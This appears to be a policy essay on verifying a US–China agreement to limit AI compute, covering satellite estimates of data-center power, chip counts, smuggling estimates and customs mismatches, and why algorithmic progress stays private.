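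Thermal images might show which equipment is running. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, claims that its 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, shows which cooling units and substations were active and which were dormant. The company's announcement doesn't compare the image with metered consumption, so it supports judging whether equipment is on or off but not estimating how much power it draws. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal cameras on drones, which get closer, but a government can keep a rival's drones out of its airspace.

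Electricity meters measure a site's power draw exactly. Data centers draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, so utility records could also help find unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that getting this data requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival state would not normally have.

The owner knows how much power the site is drawing at every moment but not when a rival photographs it. An image taken during repairs would suggest restraint, and an owner could make idle chips look busy by leaving the fans running. The two sides can therefore share a rough idea of whether a site is active, but hardly of how much power it uses. This favors limits on what states build over limits on how much they run it, though building limits don't help if the agreement is meant to stop states from using existing data centers.

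### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI calculates the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 MW. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, that is enough for about 630,000 chips. Nvidia's newer B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, where the site's power rose by 206 MW when Epoch AI added 100,800 B300s to its count. At that rate Colossus 2 could power only about 460,000 chips, but each would do the work of roughly 2.5 H100s.

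Counting in H100-equivalents does not remove the problem, because chips differ in how much computing they do per kilowatt. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates from November 2026. The last column shows how much computing power 946 MW would supply at a site with the same mix of chips.

| Site and main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at 946 MW |
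|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (Google TPU v7) | 210 MW | 293,000 | 0.72 | 1,320,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Nvidia) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | 1,170,000 |
| Colossus 2 (Nvidia) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | 1,112,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon Trainium) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 | 750,000 |
| Horinger (Huawei Ascend 910C) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 | 450,000 |
| Wuhu (Huawei chips and Nvidia H20) | 197 MW | 53,000 | 3.72 | 250,000 |

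Two observers who agreed on 946 MW could still differ by a factor of five in their estimates of computing power if they disagreed about the chips.

Two governments could agree on a data center's power draw and still differ by almost half in their estimates of its computing capacity if they assumed it held different chips. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the Huawei campus in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. Its analysts had previously assumed that the site held about 100,000 Ascend 910C chips, and now assumed a mixture of four types, nearly half of them Nvidia H20s.

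Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip without photographs, from estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the analysts worked out the number of chips at Horinger from Huawei's sales in the same way.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers who study computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data center or about its power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images still allow independent checks on construction and broad estimates of capacity. Evidence from Epoch AI supports the Federation's view on power capacity and Heim and Pilz's view on chips.

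A data center's owner knows exactly which chips it installed, but it does not know what its rival assumed about them or whether an informant has given the rival the real number. An estimate of computing power can therefore be private even if both states share a reading of the building.

A limit stated in megawatts avoids the dispute about chips, but it allows more computing every year as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Together these trends imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the leading site doubles about every two years.

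The same limit would also affect the two countries unequally. Xataka cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's. By that estimate, a Chinese data center would have about 40 percent of the computing power of an American one with the same power supply. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power supply but 7 percent of its computing power. Beijing would therefore have reason to object to equal limits in megawatts, while Washington would have reason to object to limits on the number of chips because it could not count them.

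### What the chips are doing

Dense cooling equipment suggests that a data center holds AI chips. At Horinger, Epoch AI's analysts attribute AI chips only to the west and south zones, which have this equipment, because the north zone lacks it. Bitcoin mines can be mistaken for AI data centers because they also draw large, continuous loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. Analysts can also miss AI chips where cooling equipment is less visible. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips.

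Even when observers know that a site is for AI, they may not know whose it is. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese campus with 221 MW of IT power. Until 30 October 2026 it listed the data-center company VNET as owner of the chips. It now lists ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, with the label "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that American cloud companies also rent capacity to AI developers, sometimes on secret terms.

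For an agreement to stop training, the most important question about a site is whether it trains new models or serves users of existing ones, and satellite images give almost no evidence about this. Outsiders rely mainly on what people tell them. VNET has described its Ulanqab campus as a site for large language models that handles training-related requests. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, with no current plans to train on them. The sources are unnamed people familiar with the matter, and DeepSeek could later use the chips for training without any change that a satellite would record.

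Patterns in power use might distinguish training from serving, since the two load the chips differently. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that classifying chip activity from power use would be difficult if a state were trying to disguise it. The remaining evidence would come from informants and intercepted messages, which a rival would usually keep secret, and from company statements, which it would usually doubt. Two governments could therefore disagree for years about whether a building was used for training or serving, without either knowing what the other believed.

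### Chinese and American sites

In late 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent), up from 15 percent a year earlier. Most of the sites are in the United States, but the analysts include smaller sites in other countries to balance the coverage.

Analysts can study American data centers through public documents. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air-quality permit. The application often lists the number and size of the generators and the planned buildings, and sometimes includes blueprints. Tax agreements and notices from grid operators provide further details. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* draws on regulatory filings as well as images. In China, the Horinger estimate rests on images, company disclosures and local government announcements,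 and the estimate for VNET's campus uses no filings. Chinese operators also often put a roof over their substations, which hides one of the main clues to power capacity.

Chinese sites can still be cross-checked. For four densely cooled buildings at Horinger, Xataka reports 286 MW of cooling capacity, compared with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. The highest figure is about 1.3 times the lowest, close to the spread among the six estimates for Abilene.

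Public documents also suit an agreement because the US government can read the same permits as Chinese analysts and knows that they have read them. Beijing knows less about Washington's conclusions on Horinger, because they depend more on assumptions about chips. But documents can be out of date. When Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, the permits still described the original plan. Company announcements are even less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists found inconsistencies between announcements and images for both a data center in the United Arab Emirates and the first Colossus site in Memphis.

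Epoch AI's database may be the closest thing to a public signal for Chinese sites, since Chinese and American officials can both easily read what it publishes about Horinger. If both governments relied on its figures, they would always agree, even when the figures were wrong. They are unlikely to do so while each trusts its own intelligence more, but a site's owner can at least learn from a published estimate what a well-informed outsider would believe.

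### Where a limit should lie

Suppose two states agree to limit each site to 100 MW, and two observers estimate each site's power with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 15 percent. A site with 95 MW complies, but its estimates have a standard deviation of 14.25 MW, so each observer puts it above 100 MW with probability 0.36. Their estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit with probability 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or 46 percent. For a 40 MW site, an estimate above 100 MW would require an error of ten standard deviations, so the observers would almost never disagree about compliance.

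Real errors may be larger than 15 percent. If 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, as with Epoch AI's, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is about 26 percent. The table gives the chance that the two observers disagree about whether a 100 MW limit has been exceeded.

| True power of the site | Errors of 15% | Errors as large as Epoch AI's |
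|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | below 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 60 MW | below 0.01% | 5% |
| 80 MW | 9% | 32% |
| 95 MW | 46% | 49% |
| 120 MW | 23% | 37% |
| 160 MW | 1% | 7% |
| 200 MW | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The owner of a 95 MW site knows the site complies, but even in the first column it can correctly predict its rival's verdict only 64 percent of the time. A state that uses its full allowance, as both superpowers did with their 150-kiloton nuclear tests, puts its sites where verdicts are hardest to predict.

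The limit should therefore be set at a size that neither side has much reason to build. If lawful sites stay below 40 MW and a breach is not worth the risk below 200 MW, observers will nearly always agree on whether a site exceeds a limit of 100 MW, even if their estimates have errors as large as Epoch AI's. If ordinary commercial data centers cluster between 80 and 120 MW, the same limit will cause constant disputes.

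False alarms become more likely as the number of sites grows. With 15 percent errors, an observer wrongly puts a single 80 MW site above the limit about 5 percent of the time. If a state has twenty such sites, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 62 percent. For twenty 60 MW sites, it is below 0.01 percent.

States could also agree that readings between, say, 70 and 140 MW count as neither clean nor an alarm. Two observers of the 95 MW site would then directly contradict each other in fewer than one case in ten thousand, instead of in 46 percent of cases. Mailath and Morris's definition allows uninterpretable signals like these only if they are rare, but almost every reading of the 95 MW site would be one. A middle band therefore works only if few sites are in it.

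These calculations treat the two observers' errors as independent. Observers who use the same images and the same formula for cooling towers will make some of the same mistakes, so they will agree more often than the table suggests. The owner knows the true figure but may still not see why an alarm went off.

Safety arguments favor a lower limit. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which need about as much power as a few houses with electric heating. Outside observers could not detect clusters that small. Even a 10 MW limit would be at the edge of reliable detection, in a size range with more data centers. One estimate puts between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A limit meant to prevent dangerous capabilities also has to come down as algorithms improve.

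### Hiding and dispersal

So far the owner has not tried to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if it does, observers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site near 100,000 would be hard to hide. They estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips, which is the number that nobody seems able to trace to an owner. They also say active concealment is under-investigated, so the range is more a judgment than a measurement.

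Different methods of concealment hide different signals. An owner can put a small data center in an existing factory or city building, where nothing outside distinguishes it. Putting a large one underground hides the halls, but 100 MW of heat still has to leave through cooling towers, a river or some other outlet, and a thermal image might show it. Generating electricity on site avoids utility records but adds turbines or wind farms that satellites can photograph. The builders of Colossus 2 put its gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, but Epoch AI's analysts found them and used them to judge how much of the site was operating. The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab draws on 420 MW of wind farms, which are harder to hide than a substation.

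Dispersing data centers is a bigger threat to satellite monitoring than disguising them. In decentralized training, several data centers work on one model and exchange their results over a network. Scher and Thiergart expect lawful developers to keep using a few large sites, but a state that is breaking an agreement to spread a training run across many small ones, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total, but each would draw only about 5 MW, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. A per-site limit would not prevent this, because every site would comply with it.

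Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centers and scattered chips as a separate task from checking declared ones. They list satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, including national intelligence, though they call its effectiveness unclear and its findings are harder for third parties to verify.

Hiding a data center turns a shared signal into a private one mainly when the owner can't predict whether the rival will find it. If the site is almost certain to stay hidden, the owner knows that the rival sees no sign of it, so the signal is false but still shared. If the site is almost certain to appear in commercial images, the owner can expect the rival to be alarmed. But an owner that thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of having found the site can only guess what the rival believes, and a rival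 that learned of the site from an informant has reason to keep quiet. Sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents probably fall in this uncertain range.

The possibility of secret sites also affects states that have none. A government that believes such sites are possible will act on reports from informants and intercepts, and some of those reports will describe sites that do not exist. The accused state cannot predict these false alarms, and it cannot disprove them with satellite images, because the alleged site is one that the images would not show. When both sides are keeping an agreement, every alarm about a hidden site is false, and usually only the accused state knows this.

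Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking AI chips than into searching for secret data centers. Chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would restrict, and only a few companies can make them. Chips also remain on a register whether their owner installs them in one hall or spreads them across twenty.

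## Chip shipments, legal and smuggled

A register of chips works only if sellers report every sale and buyers leave the chips where the register lists them. The flow of American-designed chips into China is the best available test of whether anyone could keep such a register. The US government has restricted that flow since October 2022, when it banned exports of the most powerful AI chips. It tightened the ban a year later, and in April 2025 it began to require a license even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. China never agreed to these controls, so smuggling chips doesn't violate any agreement between the two governments. But if they did agree to limit their chips, they would have to count the same shipments.

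### Legal purchases

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has legally bought just over 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign AI chips, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. An analyst at the newsletter, which covers China and technology, listed the AI chips that American companies could lawfully sell in China, estimated how many they had sold, and converted the numbers into H100-equivalents.

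| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Until October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

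The top of the range is only 1.4 times the bottom, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors and the chips they sold to China after 2022 were mostly versions made for that market. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so analysts have to estimate China's share. ChinaTalk took the Nvidia figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press as the sources of its sales data.

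Both governments can also see much of this trade. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes how Washington now rules case by case on sales of the H20 and the stronger H200. Beijing discourages purchases of American chips but made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A sale that both governments must approve is close to a public signal, since each knows that the other has a record of it.

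They could still disagree about what the records mean. Chinese customers bought nearly 2 million of these chips, but three quarters were H20s, which have only about 15 percent of an H100's computing power. Computing power is a suitable measure for training, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving users, because it moves data in and out of memory so quickly. The same sales could look small to a government worried about training and large to one worried about how many users China's models could serve.

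An accurate count of legal sales may also leave out much of what Chinese companies use. Nvidia's chief executive told investors that the company's computing business in China had fallen to zero after April 2025. Maher's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* recounts how Culper Research claimed in May 2026 that Chinese demand still accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, so its figure is weak evidence. A sales total alone cannot settle the dispute, because a chip that Nvidia sells in Malaysia can end up in Shanghai.

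### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The analysts estimated the flow twice, once from chips that went missing from legal trade and once from chips on sale inside China.

For the missing chips, they collected allegations from court cases and news reports. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the total:

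- US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth arrived.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found about 86,000. The other 50,000 may or may not be in China.

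The analysts discounted these allegations and then adjusted for undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling had come to light, with a median of 25 percent, partly because investigators find about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. The same cases imply a total eight times as large at 10 percent as at 80 percent. Their median estimate was about 530,000.

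The analysts estimated the number of chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and the analysts allowed for 38 to 150. They assumed that each dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, then added an allowance for chips bought without a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. Averaging this estimate with their other one narrowed the range, but the narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. The analysts could not tell how many of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 were also in the Supermicro indictment.

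An earlier estimate covers only 2024 and counts chips of all kinds, not H100-equivalents. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of about 140,000. Grunewald and Fist simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, place large orders directly with server makers, and pass on part of what they buy.

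| Estimate | Unit | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips | 2024 | 140,000 | 17,500 to 780,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1,600,000 |

The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are closer than they look in the table. Their medians for 2024 and 2025 combined are 378,000 and 466,000 chips, a difference of 23 percent. The difference is nearly 50 percent in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed that more of the 2025 chips were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, and a B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. About a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were A100s, each worth about 0.3 of an H100, so Epoch AI converts that estimate to about 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted the same chips as 140,000.

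New evidence can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Supermicro case. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Their later median for 2024 was eleven times as high.

### Two customs records of one flow

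Customs records can reveal smuggling even if nobody catches the smuggler. The exporting country records a shipment when it leaves and the importing country records it when it arrives, so the same trade should appear in two sets of official figures. Economists call these paired records mirror trade statistics and look for fraud where they don't match.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade seldom match exactly, even when the trade is legal, because the importer's figure usually includes freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Indirect routes can cause much larger gaps, for example if Malaysia records a server's destination as Hong Kong while China records its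 origin as Malaysia. Epoch AI therefore describes the gap as "consistent with" smuggling, not as proof of it.

If the entire $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's other cases. That is about a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, though its list of allegations may already include some of these servers.

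The exporter's figure can be too low when servers are shipped under a false description. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) describes 30 servers, worth about $12 million, that customs officers intercepted at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in October 2026. They were listed as electric components in the shipping papers. Such a shipment would not appear among Malaysia's server exports, but it would appear among China's server imports if the recipient declared it correctly. If the exporter and recipient both used the false description, neither country would record the shipment as servers.

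Suppose an agreement raised an alarm when China's server imports from Malaysia exceeded $1 billion over two years. Malaysia's figure would fall below that threshold, and China's would exceed it. Both figures are official and public, so governments that trusted different ones could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as Washington and Moscow did over seismic waves. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance which figure counts.

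But Chinese customs may have recorded these servers accurately because the importer had little reason to lie. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts. If the same record could show that China had broken an agreement, importers and officials would have a motive to falsify it, and the two figures might then match because both were false.

Taiwan, where much of the hardware originates, publishes a third set of records. Its exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But Malaysia was also building its own data centers, and the records don't show how many of the servers stayed there.

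### When analysts share their sources

Several groups have published evidence of smuggling, and their findings broadly agree. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also reported that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, and that Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, has owners who may have ties to China.

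These records are good evidence of smuggling and its routes, but they cannot establish the total. The 50 shipments are worth about half a percent as much as the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that documents name explicitly, and it thinks its findings almost certainly understate the amount of smuggling.

The agreement among the groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on one another:

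- C4ADS had earlier supplied procurement and trade records for a New York Times investigation.
- The New York Times is one of the six news outlets whose reports CNAS used.
- ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS.
- Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for estimating dealers' sales, and Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst all commented on its work.

News outlets then repeat the results, sometimes wrongly. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports Epoch AI's range as a number of chips, but the range is in H100-equivalents.

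Shared assumptions have the same effect as shared sources. If two analysts both start from 150,000 known smuggled chips and assume that a quarter of smuggling is detected, they will both estimate a total of 600,000, whether the true total is under 190,000 or 1.5 million.

ChinaTalk used a better check, in which two analysts separately estimated all the computing power that China can use and compared notes only at the end. One counted chips from every source and reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The other worked back from what Chinese models would need for training and use, and reached nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk says it is confident only to within a factor of ten.

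A restraint agreement would depend on what Beijing believes Washington has concluded, which none of these groups measures. Chinese officials can read every published estimate, but they cannot tell which one American officials trust. If the two governments had agreed to limit China to 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign chips, adding ChinaTalk's median for smuggled chips to its legal total would put China under the limit, at about 910,000. Adding Epoch AI's median instead would put China over it, at 1.12 million.

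A higher estimate may be closer to Washington's view. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that in November 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts and claimed that the US Department of Commerce had reached a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by each chip's own power rating. But a chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts once its server and network are included, which would reduce the count to between 750,000 and 1 million. So Beijing has a secondhand account of Washington's conclusion and would have to guess how many chips it implies.

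Beijing could also overestimate what Washington knows. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries limit its investigations inside China. In other cases the agency knows more than it reveals. It stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public, and until then Chinese officials may not have known about the alarm that American officials were acting on.

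Public accusations close this gap, though late and one case at a time. US prosecutors have brought about six smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that in December 2026 Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. Nvidia had previously said there was no evidence of diversion. After that testimony, each government could be sure the other knew smuggling was happening, but not how much smuggling the other believed there was.

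### What Beijing may not know

The owner of a data center knows how many chips it contains, but the Chinese government may not know how many smuggled chips are in China. Private dealers bring them in, and because reselling them is legal, dealers need no permit that would leave a record. Many sellers told reporters that they disguise shipments, for example as tea or toys. If the disguise lasts through Chinese customs, the official records there also list the chips as tea or toys.

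Buyers may have reason to hide the chips from Beijing as well as Washington, because Beijing wants them to buy Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the authorities often turn a blind eye to smuggled imports. These officials know about the trade but are unlikely to be counting it. Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers for *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* and found that dealers were supplying the H200 before Beijing had confirmed whether it would allow the chip. State bodies issue many such tenders, so Beijing could do the same search. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a difficulty for American regulators that Beijing would also face: restricted chips are often a few lines in a large order from many vendors.

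There seems to be an official Chinese total. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16-bit precision and two at the less exact 8-bit, so the figure could mean 1.6 million H100-equivalents or 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two totals agree without knowing which precision the official figure uses and whether it includes smuggled chips.

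The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte shipped a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, with all the required export permits. About a year later, the rack turned up in a Shanghai data center, and Gigabyte traced it by serial number. Until then, a register based on export permits would have placed it in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister has since asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian customers, so his government evidently lacks a full list.

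Inspections have not solved the problem either. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Grunewald and Fist propose software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, and they suggest that Washington make periodic proof a condition of export. This would give American officials a far better estimate of how many exported chips end up in China, but they would have to show Beijing the results for it to become shared intelligence.

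Private smuggling also weakens deterrence. In the AI game, each state knows whether it is racing. If smugglers bring in chips that Beijing neither ordered nor counted, Washington can detect a real breach that Beijing believes is a false alarm. The 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips could cause the opposite error. If they are in a third country, Washington could suspect a breach that never happened, and Beijing would have to prove that it doesn't have the chips.

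### Chinese chips and rented computing power

Beijing should have its best information on chips made in China, because it can ask the makers. Outsiders have to rely on estimates, and McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* collects three for 2025. The US Department of Commerce put China's output at 200,000 chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans put that company's at 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it lacked advanced memory, though it could make enough processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for many more. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of export controls, which makes it harder to work out what China can produce alone.

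ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese makers have supplied a total of about 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), more than three quarters of them from Huawei. It counts Huawei's Ascend 910C as 77 percent of an H100, but researchers at DeepSeek found that the chip performs about 60 percent as well. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. McGuire had earlier estimated 4 percent for 2026, using assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei. Huawei publishes specifications for its planned chips, so both governments can start from the same claims about how good the chips are, though not about how many will be made.

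A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train a model on them over the internet, without any shipment to China. American rules long permitted this because they restricted where chips went, not who used them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than from any other source. Its analyst included a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements, and he calls the estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

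Washington has since moved to close this route, and new licensing rules for Southeast Asia took effect in November 2026, so the conditions behind the estimate may not last. Renting servers leaves contracts, and a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would give Washington information it now lacks. But the name on a contract may not reveal who is behind the rental. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a Chinese developer that rented servers in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its controls, the data center asked the developer to register a company in Malaysia instead, so the customer on record became a Malaysian company.

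## Algorithmic progress and unreleased models as private information

Chips and data centers have physical locations, and even renting servers leaves a contract, but a better training method may exist only in a few files and in the minds of the researchers who found it.

### Why a new method leaves no trace

Researchers can test a new idea on very little hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which it replaced. According to Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the training runs used at most 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. One H100 GPU performs about 10¹⁵ a second, so at full speed it could finish the largest run in about 17 minutes. Even at this scale, the transformer matched the LSTM's performance with up to 26 times less computing power.

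Developers also need bigger tests, because many ideas that work in small runs fail in large ones. A big test occupies many chips, but from outside the building it looks like any other use of them. Once a method works, a developer can use it in the next training run. Scher and Thiergart point out that methods for running models more cheaply cut costs immediately.

The developer's own government may know little more than the rival does. Private companies make many of these discoveries, so a government that doesn't ask them is in much the same position as Beijing is with smuggled chips.

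### How a method comes to light

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists whistleblowers, interviews and traditional intelligence as sources that governments could use without developing new technology. All depend on people who know about the work. Without such sources, outsiders have to wait until the developer publishes or releases something, or until its staff leave.

| What comes out | How long it takes | Who learns of it | What it reveals |
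|---|---|---|---|
| A research paper | Six months or more for some sensitive work, and sometimes never | Everyone at once | The method |
| A closed model | As long as the developer holds it back | Everyone at once | What the model can do |
| A departing employee | Unpredictable | The new employer | Some of the method |
| Open weights | As long as the developer holds them back | Everyone at once | What the model can do and its design, but seldom its training data |

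The delay before papers are published has grown. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) recounts how Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers to keep competitors from benefiting. The Financial Times first reported the change in April 2025. When such a paper is published, both governments can read it on the same day.

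Departing employees spread knowledge sooner but unevenly. Fortune cites an analysis by the firm Zeki, which found that 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Most of this knowledge therefore moved between American companies. If a researcher joined a company in a rival state, the old employer would know about the move but not what the researcher had passed on.

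Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download. Both governments can run the same tests on the same model, but neither can tell from the release date how long the developer had been privately using the method behind it.

### Estimates of the pace

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because analysts measure different things.

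Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed to train a model to a given score halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. Their 95 percent range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to annual gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

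Because those tests became too easy for newer models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 38 tests and 179 models on a single capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their formula is C = k × log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the computing power used to train it, and b is the quality of its methods. The constant k measures how much capability rises with computing power. If k is small, growth in computing power explains little of the improvement, so better methods must explain more of it.

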